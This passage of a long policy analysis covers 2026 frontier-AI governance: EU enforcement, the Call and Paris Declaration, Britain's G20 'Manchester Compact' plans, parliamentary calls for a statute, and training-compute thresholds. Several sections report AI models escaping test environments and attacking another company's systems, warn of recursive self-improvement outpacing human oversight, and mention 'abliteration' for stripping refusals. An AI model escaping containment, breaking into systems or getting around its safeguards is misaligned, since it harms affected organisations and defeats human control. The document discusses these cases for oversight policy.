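The more serious objection is that regulators are slow. The EU's enforcement powers began two years after the AI Act came into force. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the second of those years. But it did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began.

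Since then, the Commission has moved faster. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, and it can order interim measures before a case ends. But it was still asking about July's hacks in the autumn, when the developers already had newer models. Reporting duties based on subjects such as "loss of control" should at least stay relevant longer than a list of particular tests.

Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do. In the spring of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission announced 38 additional posts on 31 July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). These are small numbers for a job that includes checking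 model reports, inspecting weights and pursuing dozens of companies over copyright. The office's power to hire outside experts should help, but developers need people from the same small pool for their own evaluations.

Politics may limit enforcement more than staffing does. Most of the companies are American, and McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American technology firms have annoyed President Trump. The Commission might hesitate to use its strongest powers even with excellent evidence against a developer. Requests for information carry less political risk because they don't take products off the market. They already give the EU more information than a voluntary system would, but they work only as long as companies believe a fine could follow.

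## The allied leaders' calls for common standards in autumn 2026

The European Commission can question any company that offers a model in the EU. People in Canada and Kenya use the same models, but their governments have no right to see the answers. Some leaders have concluded that frontier AI needs one international standard that would require developers to test every model before release and let qualified outsiders examine it.

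The argument for common standards is that a company can launch a model in California and sell it on other continents the same day, so a weak rule in one country exposes people in all the others. Most governments don't have the staff or computers to test a frontier model. Those that do may choose different tests, which makes the results hard to compare and forces companies to repeat work. Testing has to be compulsory because a company that tests carefully would otherwise fall behind one that doesn't. Outsiders have to take part because a developer that finds a serious problem has a financial reason to play it down.

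Allied governments worked towards this position at meetings between June and November 2026. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration set it out most fully. Neither is binding, and the Paris Declaration, which came second, is weaker in several respects.

### Evian and Sydney

France chaired the G7 in 2026. The group's digital ministers adopted a declaration in Paris on 29 May that included secure AI among its four priorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026). At Evian in June, the G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

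Sharing findings only among trusted partners is hard to combine with a worldwide standard. A small group of governments can exchange findings that would be dangerous to publish, such as how a model broke into a particular system. But countries outside the group would have to trust its members' assurance that a model was safe.

The Five Eyes countries' home affairs and security ministers, not their technology ministers, met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Most of their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), is about hostile states, terrorism and organised crime, and it describes AI throughout as making these problems worse. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said a "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat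 Terrorism, Organised Crime*. DPMC's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (2024) had already included a section on AI risks.

The ministers "committed to deepen collaboration with industry", including by "enabling timely access to frontier models". They did not say who would get this access. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cyber security, so the access may be meant for agencies that want to find flaws in their own systems as much as for those that want to test the models for dangers. In either case, developers would give access to governments but would give the public nothing.

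The ministers "discussed" which characteristics might mean a model needs more government scrutiny, but they published no list. They also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials had rehearsed an AI emergency.

The United States supports the Sydney communiqué, but not the two declarations that followed. Its support is not very surprising, because President Trump had signed an order in June that sought early access to models for American agencies, and all of the communiqué's requests fall within the scope of that order.

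### The Call of 21 September

Norway and Finland launched the Call as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, after a summer in which AI models had broken out of test environments and into real systems. The leaders wrote that scientists and executives were warning that "the pace of development could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They also wanted to strengthen oversight without making access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries, which helps to explain why Kenya and South Africa signed.

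The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has three operative clauses, all of which depend on the words "call for".

Under clause 1, companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Presumably, the protocols would be public and the evaluators would have access to the model. The clause does not specify who would receive the test results.

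The leaders asked companies to write protocols that include mandatory tests, but did not ask governments to pass laws requiring them. They may well have had a legal duty in mind, but a company could arguably meet the request by making tests compulsory for its own staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the request as a call for mandatory testing before release, though the wording is less clear than that.

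Clause 2 calls on governments and regional organisations to co-ordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Governments would presumably share these reports with one another, which they can do only if developers have told them about the incidents. The EU and California require developers to report some of these incidents. Many signatories have no such rule, and the clause does not call on them to adopt one. It also doesn't define a serious incident or set a deadline. The clause also calls on governments to make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".

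Clause 3 is the most ambitious in substance, though "explore" is the weakest verb in any of the clauses. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, help check whether developers meet them, and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a body would need a lot of information, including notice that a model had crossed a threshold and the evidence for it. The clause does not specify who would provide this or what the thresholds would be.

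Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc counted 21 countries, and the Future of Life Institute counted 22. The official Finnish list of 21 September has twenty countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

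The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. This may explain the higher figure, although the Call also stayed open for more leaders to endorse.

Only two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, joined at the launch. The US, China, France, Japan and India did not sign, and neither did Britain, whose prime minister was planning his own G20 agreement. Italy and South Korea are not on the Finnish list. The day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

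No company signed the Call, but some were asking for similar measures. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

### Canada and Australia

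Canada and Australia were the only Five Eyes members to sign the Call at its launch, but they have since taken different paths.

Canada has also proposed a "technology stability" body. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. The board's members, which include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, agree on standards for the financial system and are relied on to put them into national law. If a technology body worked the same way, it could get countries to agree on what developers should report without a treaty. But few countries have a regulator for frontier models, while bank regulators existed long before the Financial Stability Board. Canada later signed the Paris Declaration as well.

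Australia hosted the Sydney meeting and signed the Call, but it is not on the official list for Paris. At home, it plans national AI laws by early 2027. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) describes a framework that will set minimum requirements for large data centres, citing concerns about energy, water and land use. Such rules would be useful to people living near data centres, but they would not require disclosure of what the models running there can do. Australia therefore supports much more disclosure internationally than it has described requiring at home.

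### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November, which about fifty leaders, executives and researchers attended in person or by video. Macron said AI posed "real risks to our collective security", according to Stanciuc. According to the preamble, frontier models cross borders and no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". The preamble lists three areas of consensus, including the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in transparency and incident reporting.

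The table below follows the order of the full text on Government.nl.

| Subject | Who would disclose | To whom | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | All "are committed to establishing" it |
| Non-sensitive evaluation findings | All signatories | The public | "agree to publish" |
| Compliance with national safety standards | Developers, by implication | National authorities and outside evaluators | "commit to ensure" |
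| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Nobody | Nobody | Policymakers "recognize the need" for clarity |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Not stated | "commit to disclose" |
| Outside evaluation of models | Developers | Independent evaluators | Commit to "support" it "where appropriate" |
| Means of shutting a model down | Nobody | Nobody | Developers "commit to implement" them |
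| Removal of a model's safeguards | Nobody | Nobody | Developers "acknowledge the risk" |
| Internal monitoring and governance | Staff | Their own company | Developers "recognize the importance" |
| Serious incidents and warning signs | Companies and governments | Each other | "recognize the value" of sharing |
| Concerns about systemic risk | Whistleblowers | Governments | Policymakers "commit to offer" safe channels |

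None of these verbs creates a legal duty, but they differ in strength. A company that breaks a plain promise has more to explain than one that only recognised the value of doing something and then didn't do it.

The developers' plainest promise is to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. It has no exceptions, but it doesn't specify a recipient, format or date. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish most of this in their system cards, so the promise probably changes little for them. It requires less than California's law, which also makes large developers publish the results of their risk assessments.

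The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators access for two weeks before a launch can therefore keep that arrangement. An earlier sentence is stricter and commits all the signatories to "strict compliance" with national safety standards, under official oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A developer that wanted to avoid evaluation would cite the looser sentence, and the text has no rule for which one prevails.

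The stricter sentence also depends on standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". France, Finland and the Netherlands have the EU's AI Act. In a country without standards for frontier models, a developer could satisfy that sentence without meeting any standard.

The agreement to publish findings in a standard format could be the most useful part of the Declaration for outsiders. A shared public repository would let them compare developers' documents, which earlier frameworks made difficult. It "could encompass" red-teaming protocols and the results of stress tests, among other things. Its usefulness would depend heavily on who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish. If each company decides for itself, the repository will probably contain mostly favorable findings.

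The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on incident categories and sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Including "AI control incidents" is an improvement because the category seems to cover a model that escapes its test environment without injuring anyone, the kind of case that went unreported in California. But nobody has promised to report such incidents. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is tentative even for a diplomatic statement.

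Two of the commitments go beyond what most disclosure laws contain. Developers promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", but they don't promise to report any shutdowns. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be employees or "other relevant stakeholders", whereas California's new protections cover only certain safety staff. Most governments would have to change their employment law to protect whistleblowers from retaliation by an employer, so voters and journalists can check whether they keep this promise.

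The Declaration also has a clause on open-weight models, in which developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They do not say what a company should disclose when it publishes weights that people can edit in this way.

The Paris Declaration omits some of the Call's main demands. It drops mandatory testing before release and uses "must mandate" only for risk management within companies. It also replaces the international institution with a possible co-operation mechanism. The most likely reason is that companies signed the Declaration but not the Call, so the wording had to be acceptable to them.

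### Who signed in Paris

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 9 November, lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

| | Signatories on the Dutch list of 10 November |
|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
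| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |

The Canadian page also lists four civil society supporters, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero. According to the page, the statement is still open to new endorsements.

The wording varies too. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own version, list transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as the areas that need urgent results. The Canadian copy omits "and verification", possibly because Canada posted an earlier draft. The omission matters because verification is the only item on the list that implies someone checking what companies report.

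The US did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI and Amazon are also not on the official list. Of the six companies that made the Joint Commitment with the White House in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Macron wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone), which overstated the result.

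Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Germany, Spain and the European Commission had signed the Call but are not on the Paris list. Every G7 country except Italy and the United States has now signed at least one of the texts. The general idea therefore has broad support, but the governments have not all agreed to the same wording.

### Is transparency enough?

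CeSIA, the Paris non-profit that said the Declaration lacks teeth, had been arguing for stronger measures for over a year. In a press release for a campaign to set international "red lines", CeSIA (2025) said that "fragmented national efforts will not be sufficient to manage a borderless technology". The campaign called for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Neither autumn text sets such limits.

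Without shared limits, companies can respond differently to similar risks and still keep their promises. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Under the Paris Declaration, the developer should disclose this as a known risk, but it could then release the model anyway. A rival with a stricter safety framework might hold back a similar model. Evaluators can report how a model performed, but the governments have so far left it to the companies to decide what level of performance is unacceptable.

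The Declaration also has no means of enforcement, whereas even the OECD can remove a company from its public list. The Declaration sets no deadlines and gives nobody the job of hearing complaints or reviewing progress.

Other campaigners think that better disclosure, even with enforcement, would not address the main problem. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls made during the UN week but said the situation "requires practical solutions". He wants every country to require companies to get a licence before developing an AI system and again before releasing it, and to make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives. He would also halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself, and bar companies from markets if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society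 organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a broader demand for a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

The campaigners' best evidence is the summer's hacks. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems even though OpenAI had published a safety framework. Reporting a danger doesn't remove it, and if the worst outcomes are irreversible, as these campaigners believe, an accurate report of one would be of little use.

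One reasonable defence of transparency is that it is the first stage of stricter control and can start while governments are still arguing about the rest. Governments cannot license models without reliable tests, or police a moratorium without knowing who is training what. The Declaration's stated ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations" for safe adoption, and a licensing system would need those foundations too. Smaller and poorer countries also have reasons to prefer transparency, since many of them worry at least as much about being denied the technology as about its dangers.

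This is a good argument for disclosure in general, but it fits the autumn texts badly. Anyone policing a pause would want to know about large training runs before they began. Neither the Call nor the Declaration mentions training compute or asks developers to tell a government about planned runs, whereas Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, did both.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Declaration and would probably have been much less likely to sign a moratorium, as defenders can also point out. But Google and Meta did not sign despite the mild wording, so the governments gave up a good deal of substance and still did not get all the leading developers.

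A more practical difficulty is that most of the companies are American, and the signatories cannot order a halt in California. They do control access to their own markets, so Aguirre's last demand is the most realistic of the four. The EU can already take a model off the market under the AI Act. Canada, Japan and Britain could each make test results a legal condition of sale, and together they would be hard for any developer to ignore, but none of them promised in Paris to do so.

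## Britain's plan for a G20 agreement, and Parliament's case for a statute

Britain signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, but the government has set no date for putting anything similar into law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the AI Security Institute (AISI) to work out technical standards with the industry, and the G20 countries to then agree on common principles in 2027. Any British statute on frontier AI would come later. A committee of MPs thinks Parliament should act sooner, because AISI sees new models only when companies let it.

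### The UN speech

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He said Britain would work towards shared global principles and standards that secured the transparency and access needed to develop AI safely (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was pitching Britain as an "honest broker". According to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026), he also wanted governments, not technology companies, to make the biggest decisions about AI.

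The main attraction of the G20 is that it includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Neither country signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. A G20 agreement on what developers should disclose would cover nearly all of the leading ones.

The same breadth makes a demanding agreement unlikely. G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September and adopted principles that favour flexible regulation of AI. According to MeriTalk, these include relying on existing rules for each sector instead of creating new requirements. Burnham would need the same governments to go much further within about a year.

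### AISI's best-practice paper

On 12 October, three weeks after the speech, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described its part in the plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. AISI planned to work with developers and others on the technical practices it considered most urgent, which could later inform formal technical standards. Its existing partners include the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an American government body.

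The aim is for companies to develop the most capable systems "securely and with appropriate transparency", but companies and governments could disagree a good deal about what is appropriate. AISI also said that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and only wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort.

AISI is a research organisation with no power to mandate anything, so the disclaimer partly states a fact. It may also help AISI's staff, since a company is probably more willing to discuss its failures with people who cannot fine it. But a developer can decline any practice it finds expensive or embarrassing, including telling outsiders what went wrong.

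There is a reasonable technical argument for starting with best practice. A law that requires a safety evaluation achieves little if nobody has agreed on what a good one involves. This is why the EU needed a detailed code to supplement its AI Act. The danger is that the industry as a whole is most likely to agree on practices that most companies already follow.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham at the end of November, and he had the government publish their letter the next day. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, but one possibility was "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without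 human involvement.

Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Liam Byrne published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors concluded that AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and that serious harm could follow. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

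The directors said they were "highly uncertain" about this conclusion. Burnham was less cautious and told the public that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The passages he read support the more modest claim that nobody can currently show that oversight will keep up. That is still a good reason to want more disclosure, because only the companies know how much of their research they have handed over to AI and how closely their staff supervise it. AISI will find it hard to become less uncertain without that information.

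Burnham also had more immediate worries. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions also appeared to have involved AI tools, although the investigation was unfinished. These are mostly cases of people misusing AI, which a developer's report on its internal research would do little to prevent.

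### The four guardrails

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office issued on 30 November, proposes that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Burnham wants the Compact to contain four guardrails. Only the one on openness refers directly to disclosure, so most of the right-hand column below is inferred from the guardrails' wording.

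| Guardrail | What a developer would probably have to disclose |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How it monitors its models, and evidence that staff can stop them |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What it knows about the risks, and what has gone wrong |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Its models and records, to the experts |
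| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Possibly who can use a model, and how it screens them |

The guardrail on control would require different things depending on who is supposed to notice that a model is going wrong. If only the developer is, it could comply without telling anyone outside the company. If governments are too, developers would have to share monitoring results while a model was in use, a much bigger step than publishing a system card.

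The guardrail on openness is the most useful of the four for outsiders. It covers what developers "know", which includes a lot about models they have not released. It is also firmer than the Paris Declaration, whose signatories only recognised the value of sharing information about incidents. But the statement sets no deadline beyond "quick" and does not define an incident. It also names both governments and the public as the audience, without saying which findings should go only to governments.

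Burnham went further on independent checks before the MPs than in the published statement, suggesting that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Someone working inside a company can ask why it dropped a test or ignored a warning, which a published document is unlikely to explain. Burnham has offered AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation and to other countries, many of which have no testers of their own.

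In the same session, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and he asked whether the labs would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from his conversations with the labs, some of which were worried about the lack of guardrails. That is encouraging, but he did not address the redactions. An expert who needs a company's permission to publish can check its claims but may not be able to tell the public everything they found.

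The last guardrail could be the hardest to agree on. Burnham told the MPs that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. A company can try to do this if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights. Many of the developers that publish weights are in China, which is a G20 member.

Burnham told the MPs that he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump, which was a sensible choice for someone who needs American agreement. He also stressed that Britain has no "monopoly on the wisdom here" and presented the four principles as the start of a conversation.

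### The standards promised for Miami

The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the December G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) still described these proposals as forthcoming, so the four guardrails remain the best public guide to what Britain will ask for.

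A good draft would specify what the guardrails do not: which events count as incidents, who receives the reports and how soon, and what an independent expert is entitled to see and publish. California's experience shows how much the definition of an incident matters, since officials there decided that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. If the draft covers a model that escapes from a test without injuring anyone, it will already be more useful than California's rule.

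Any draft would only be a proposal for discussion, and the summit is nearly a year away. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then, according to Business Quarter. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Several developers have meanwhile signed another set of promises in Britain. King Charles invited them and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and negotiations over the next two months produced ten principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and that the text was drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations. The signatories promise "a human-centred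 approach" to developing and applying AI.

The King's guests attracted Google and Nvidia, which had not signed President Macron's Paris Declaration a month earlier. That is mildly good news for the Manchester Compact, but it is weak evidence that the same companies would accept deadlines for reporting incidents or let inspectors into their offices.

### The committee's case for a statute

The strongest criticism of the government's approach comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Seven of its eleven members, including its chair, Byrne, belong to Burnham's Labour Party. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs then put that evidence to representatives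 of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and government officials.

Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but notes that AISI is not a regulator. At present, a company can release a model before AISI has seen it and keep quiet about an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company does not have to act on AISI's view. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

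AISI's access to new models had already proved fragile in the autumn. Politico reported in September that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change this.

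The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. Other governments have at least partly filled most of them:

| Gap in Britain | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | California defines "catastrophic risk" but lets companies set their own thresholds |
| Legal power to obtain access to models | EU inspectors can demand a model's weights and source code |
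| Independent verification of safety claims | The EU code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | California makes large developers describe their own controls |
| Safety evidence before release | Signatories to the EU code send officials a report before launch |
| Compulsory incident reporting | The EU, California and New York require it |
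| Power to restrict or halt a model | The EU has it |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing weights | The EU's safety duties cover the riskiest open-weight models |
| Liability and redress | American states can use general consumer protection and privacy laws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California protects some safety staff |

The gaps in model access, safety evidence and incident reporting matter most for disclosure, and filling one would make the others easier to fill. If a developer had to provide evidence of safety before release, officials could read its argument in time to object. A legal right of access would let AISI or another body check that evidence by testing the model. Compulsory incident reports would then show where both the company and the testers had been wrong. None of this would achieve much without the power to stop a release, which is why the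 committee also lists the lack of that power as a gap.

Britain could base most of these rules on existing ones. If a British law required much the same material as the EU code, it would cost the companies that signed the code little extra.

### Five approaches

The committee does not think that any single kind of law would be enough, and sets out five approaches that may all be necessary.

Targeted legislation would deal with known risks one at a time. This is the quickest way to fix a specific problem, such as the lack of a duty to report incidents, but legislators have to know about the problem first.

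A statutory duty to prevent harm would apply to developers more generally, much as British workplace safety law requires employers to take reasonable steps to protect people even from hazards that no regulation mentions. Such a duty would probably improve disclosure indirectly, because developers would want a written record of their precautions in case a court asked for one. However, companies would complain, with some justification, that they could not know in advance what a court would consider adequate.

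A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies when AI harms them. The committee would also make it a crime to misuse a model to cause harm. The new offence would help against fraudsters and hackers but not in a case like the Hugging Face attack.

The last approach is international co-operation, including a convention on AI safety. The committee wants Britain to use the G20 presidency to secure one in 2027 and has asked for evidence on how to do so. Burnham wants much the same internationally, although a "convention" is usually a treaty and a "compact" need not be binding. They disagree mainly over what Britain should do at home in the meantime.

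The committee also cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argues that people and businesses will not adopt it widely unless they trust it. The second claim is plausible but harder to prove, since many people already use AI without such a law. The estimates measure the value of using AI, not how much of that value depends on a new statute.

### Why ministers have not legislated

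Burnham's main reason, as he indicated when MPs asked him about an AI bill, is that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. Multinational companies would then have one set of principles to follow, and Britain would avoid passing a law it might soon have to rewrite.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit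 from the owners, which is different from being banned from training a model.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would not address the committee's concern, which is about models that American and Chinese companies train abroad and people use in Britain. A shortage of British data centres does not make those models safer.

Ministers also point to existing laws and regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, had called for immediate action. It found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body co-ordinating the regulation of AI, and complained that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The government's response of 20 November emphasised the role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter. Relying on them makes some sense for an employer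 that uses AI to discipline staff, because data protection and equality law already apply, but less for a frontier developer whose unreleased model has broken out of a test, because it isn't obvious which regulator would be responsible.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help with part of the problem by requiring essential services (such as health, energy and water), data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital attacked by an AI system would have to report the attack, but the rule is not aimed at the company that developed the system. Ministers have promised only to review whether the rules should cover government services, including those of the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham accepted that the Bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI, though it provides ways to add requirements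 later.

Ministers have not ruled out a statute. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The November Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. The money will help AISI test the models it receives, but it creates no obligation to submit them.

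Burnham's exchange with Byrne on 30 November is the closest the government has come to replying to *Guardrails for growth*. Byrne welcomed the four guardrails and said they echoed many of his committee's principles. Governments normally have two months to respond to a select committee, so a formal reply should come by mid-January 2027.

### What a British law could reach

The committee acknowledges the best argument for Burnham's order, which is that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament cannot send inspectors to San Francisco, and a developer in China that publishes its weights online may have no British office to fine.

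Parliament could still make disclosure a condition of doing business in Britain, as the EU has done in its own market. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer might delay a launch there rather than comply with a demanding law. That risk is a reason to keep the requirements close to those of the EU and California, which developers have to meet anyway.

A statute would also have helped with the 17-day interruption, because the White House only made a request, and a company with a legal duty to share its models with AISI could have cited that duty when it declined. A statute would help less against a binding American order, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. An American company facing a similar order would almost certainly obey it and risk a British fine.

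Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should make itself useful in ways that depend less on early access. For example, it could help British testing companies become trusted providers, and it could set the requirements for those that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure. This would be worthwhile with or without a statute, but it would not tell the government what a developer had found in an unreleased model.

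Passing a law first could make the G20 negotiations harder if it annoyed the Trump administration, whose agreement Burnham needs. But Britain will be asking twenty other members to support rapid incident reporting that it does not require of developers at home. A short Act that required incident reports and gave AISI a right of access would remove that embarrassment without settling harder questions, such as which risks are acceptable and who should pay for the harm. Parliament could also let ministers update the details by regulation to match whatever the G20 agreed in Manchester.

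## Which models and companies should be covered

A British statute on frontier AI would have to specify which developers it covered. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all start from training compute, because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and an official can check the calculation. But they set different thresholds and count different things towards them. Critics also argue that compute itself has become a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

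### How to estimate training compute

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give developers two formulas. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P is the number used per token.

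The other formula starts from the chips:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, U is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and L is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is close to the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 16,000 chips would finish the run in about 53 days.

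The developer then spends another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on later training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever worked. That brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶. The model crosses the legal lines at these points:

| Point in training | Total so far (FLOP) | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours into pre-training | 10²³ | EU line for general-purpose models |
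| Day 15 of pre-training | 10²⁵ | EU line for systemic risk |
| End of pre-training, day 53 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | None |
| About 91% of the way through later training | 10²⁶ | California, New York and South Korea's compute test |
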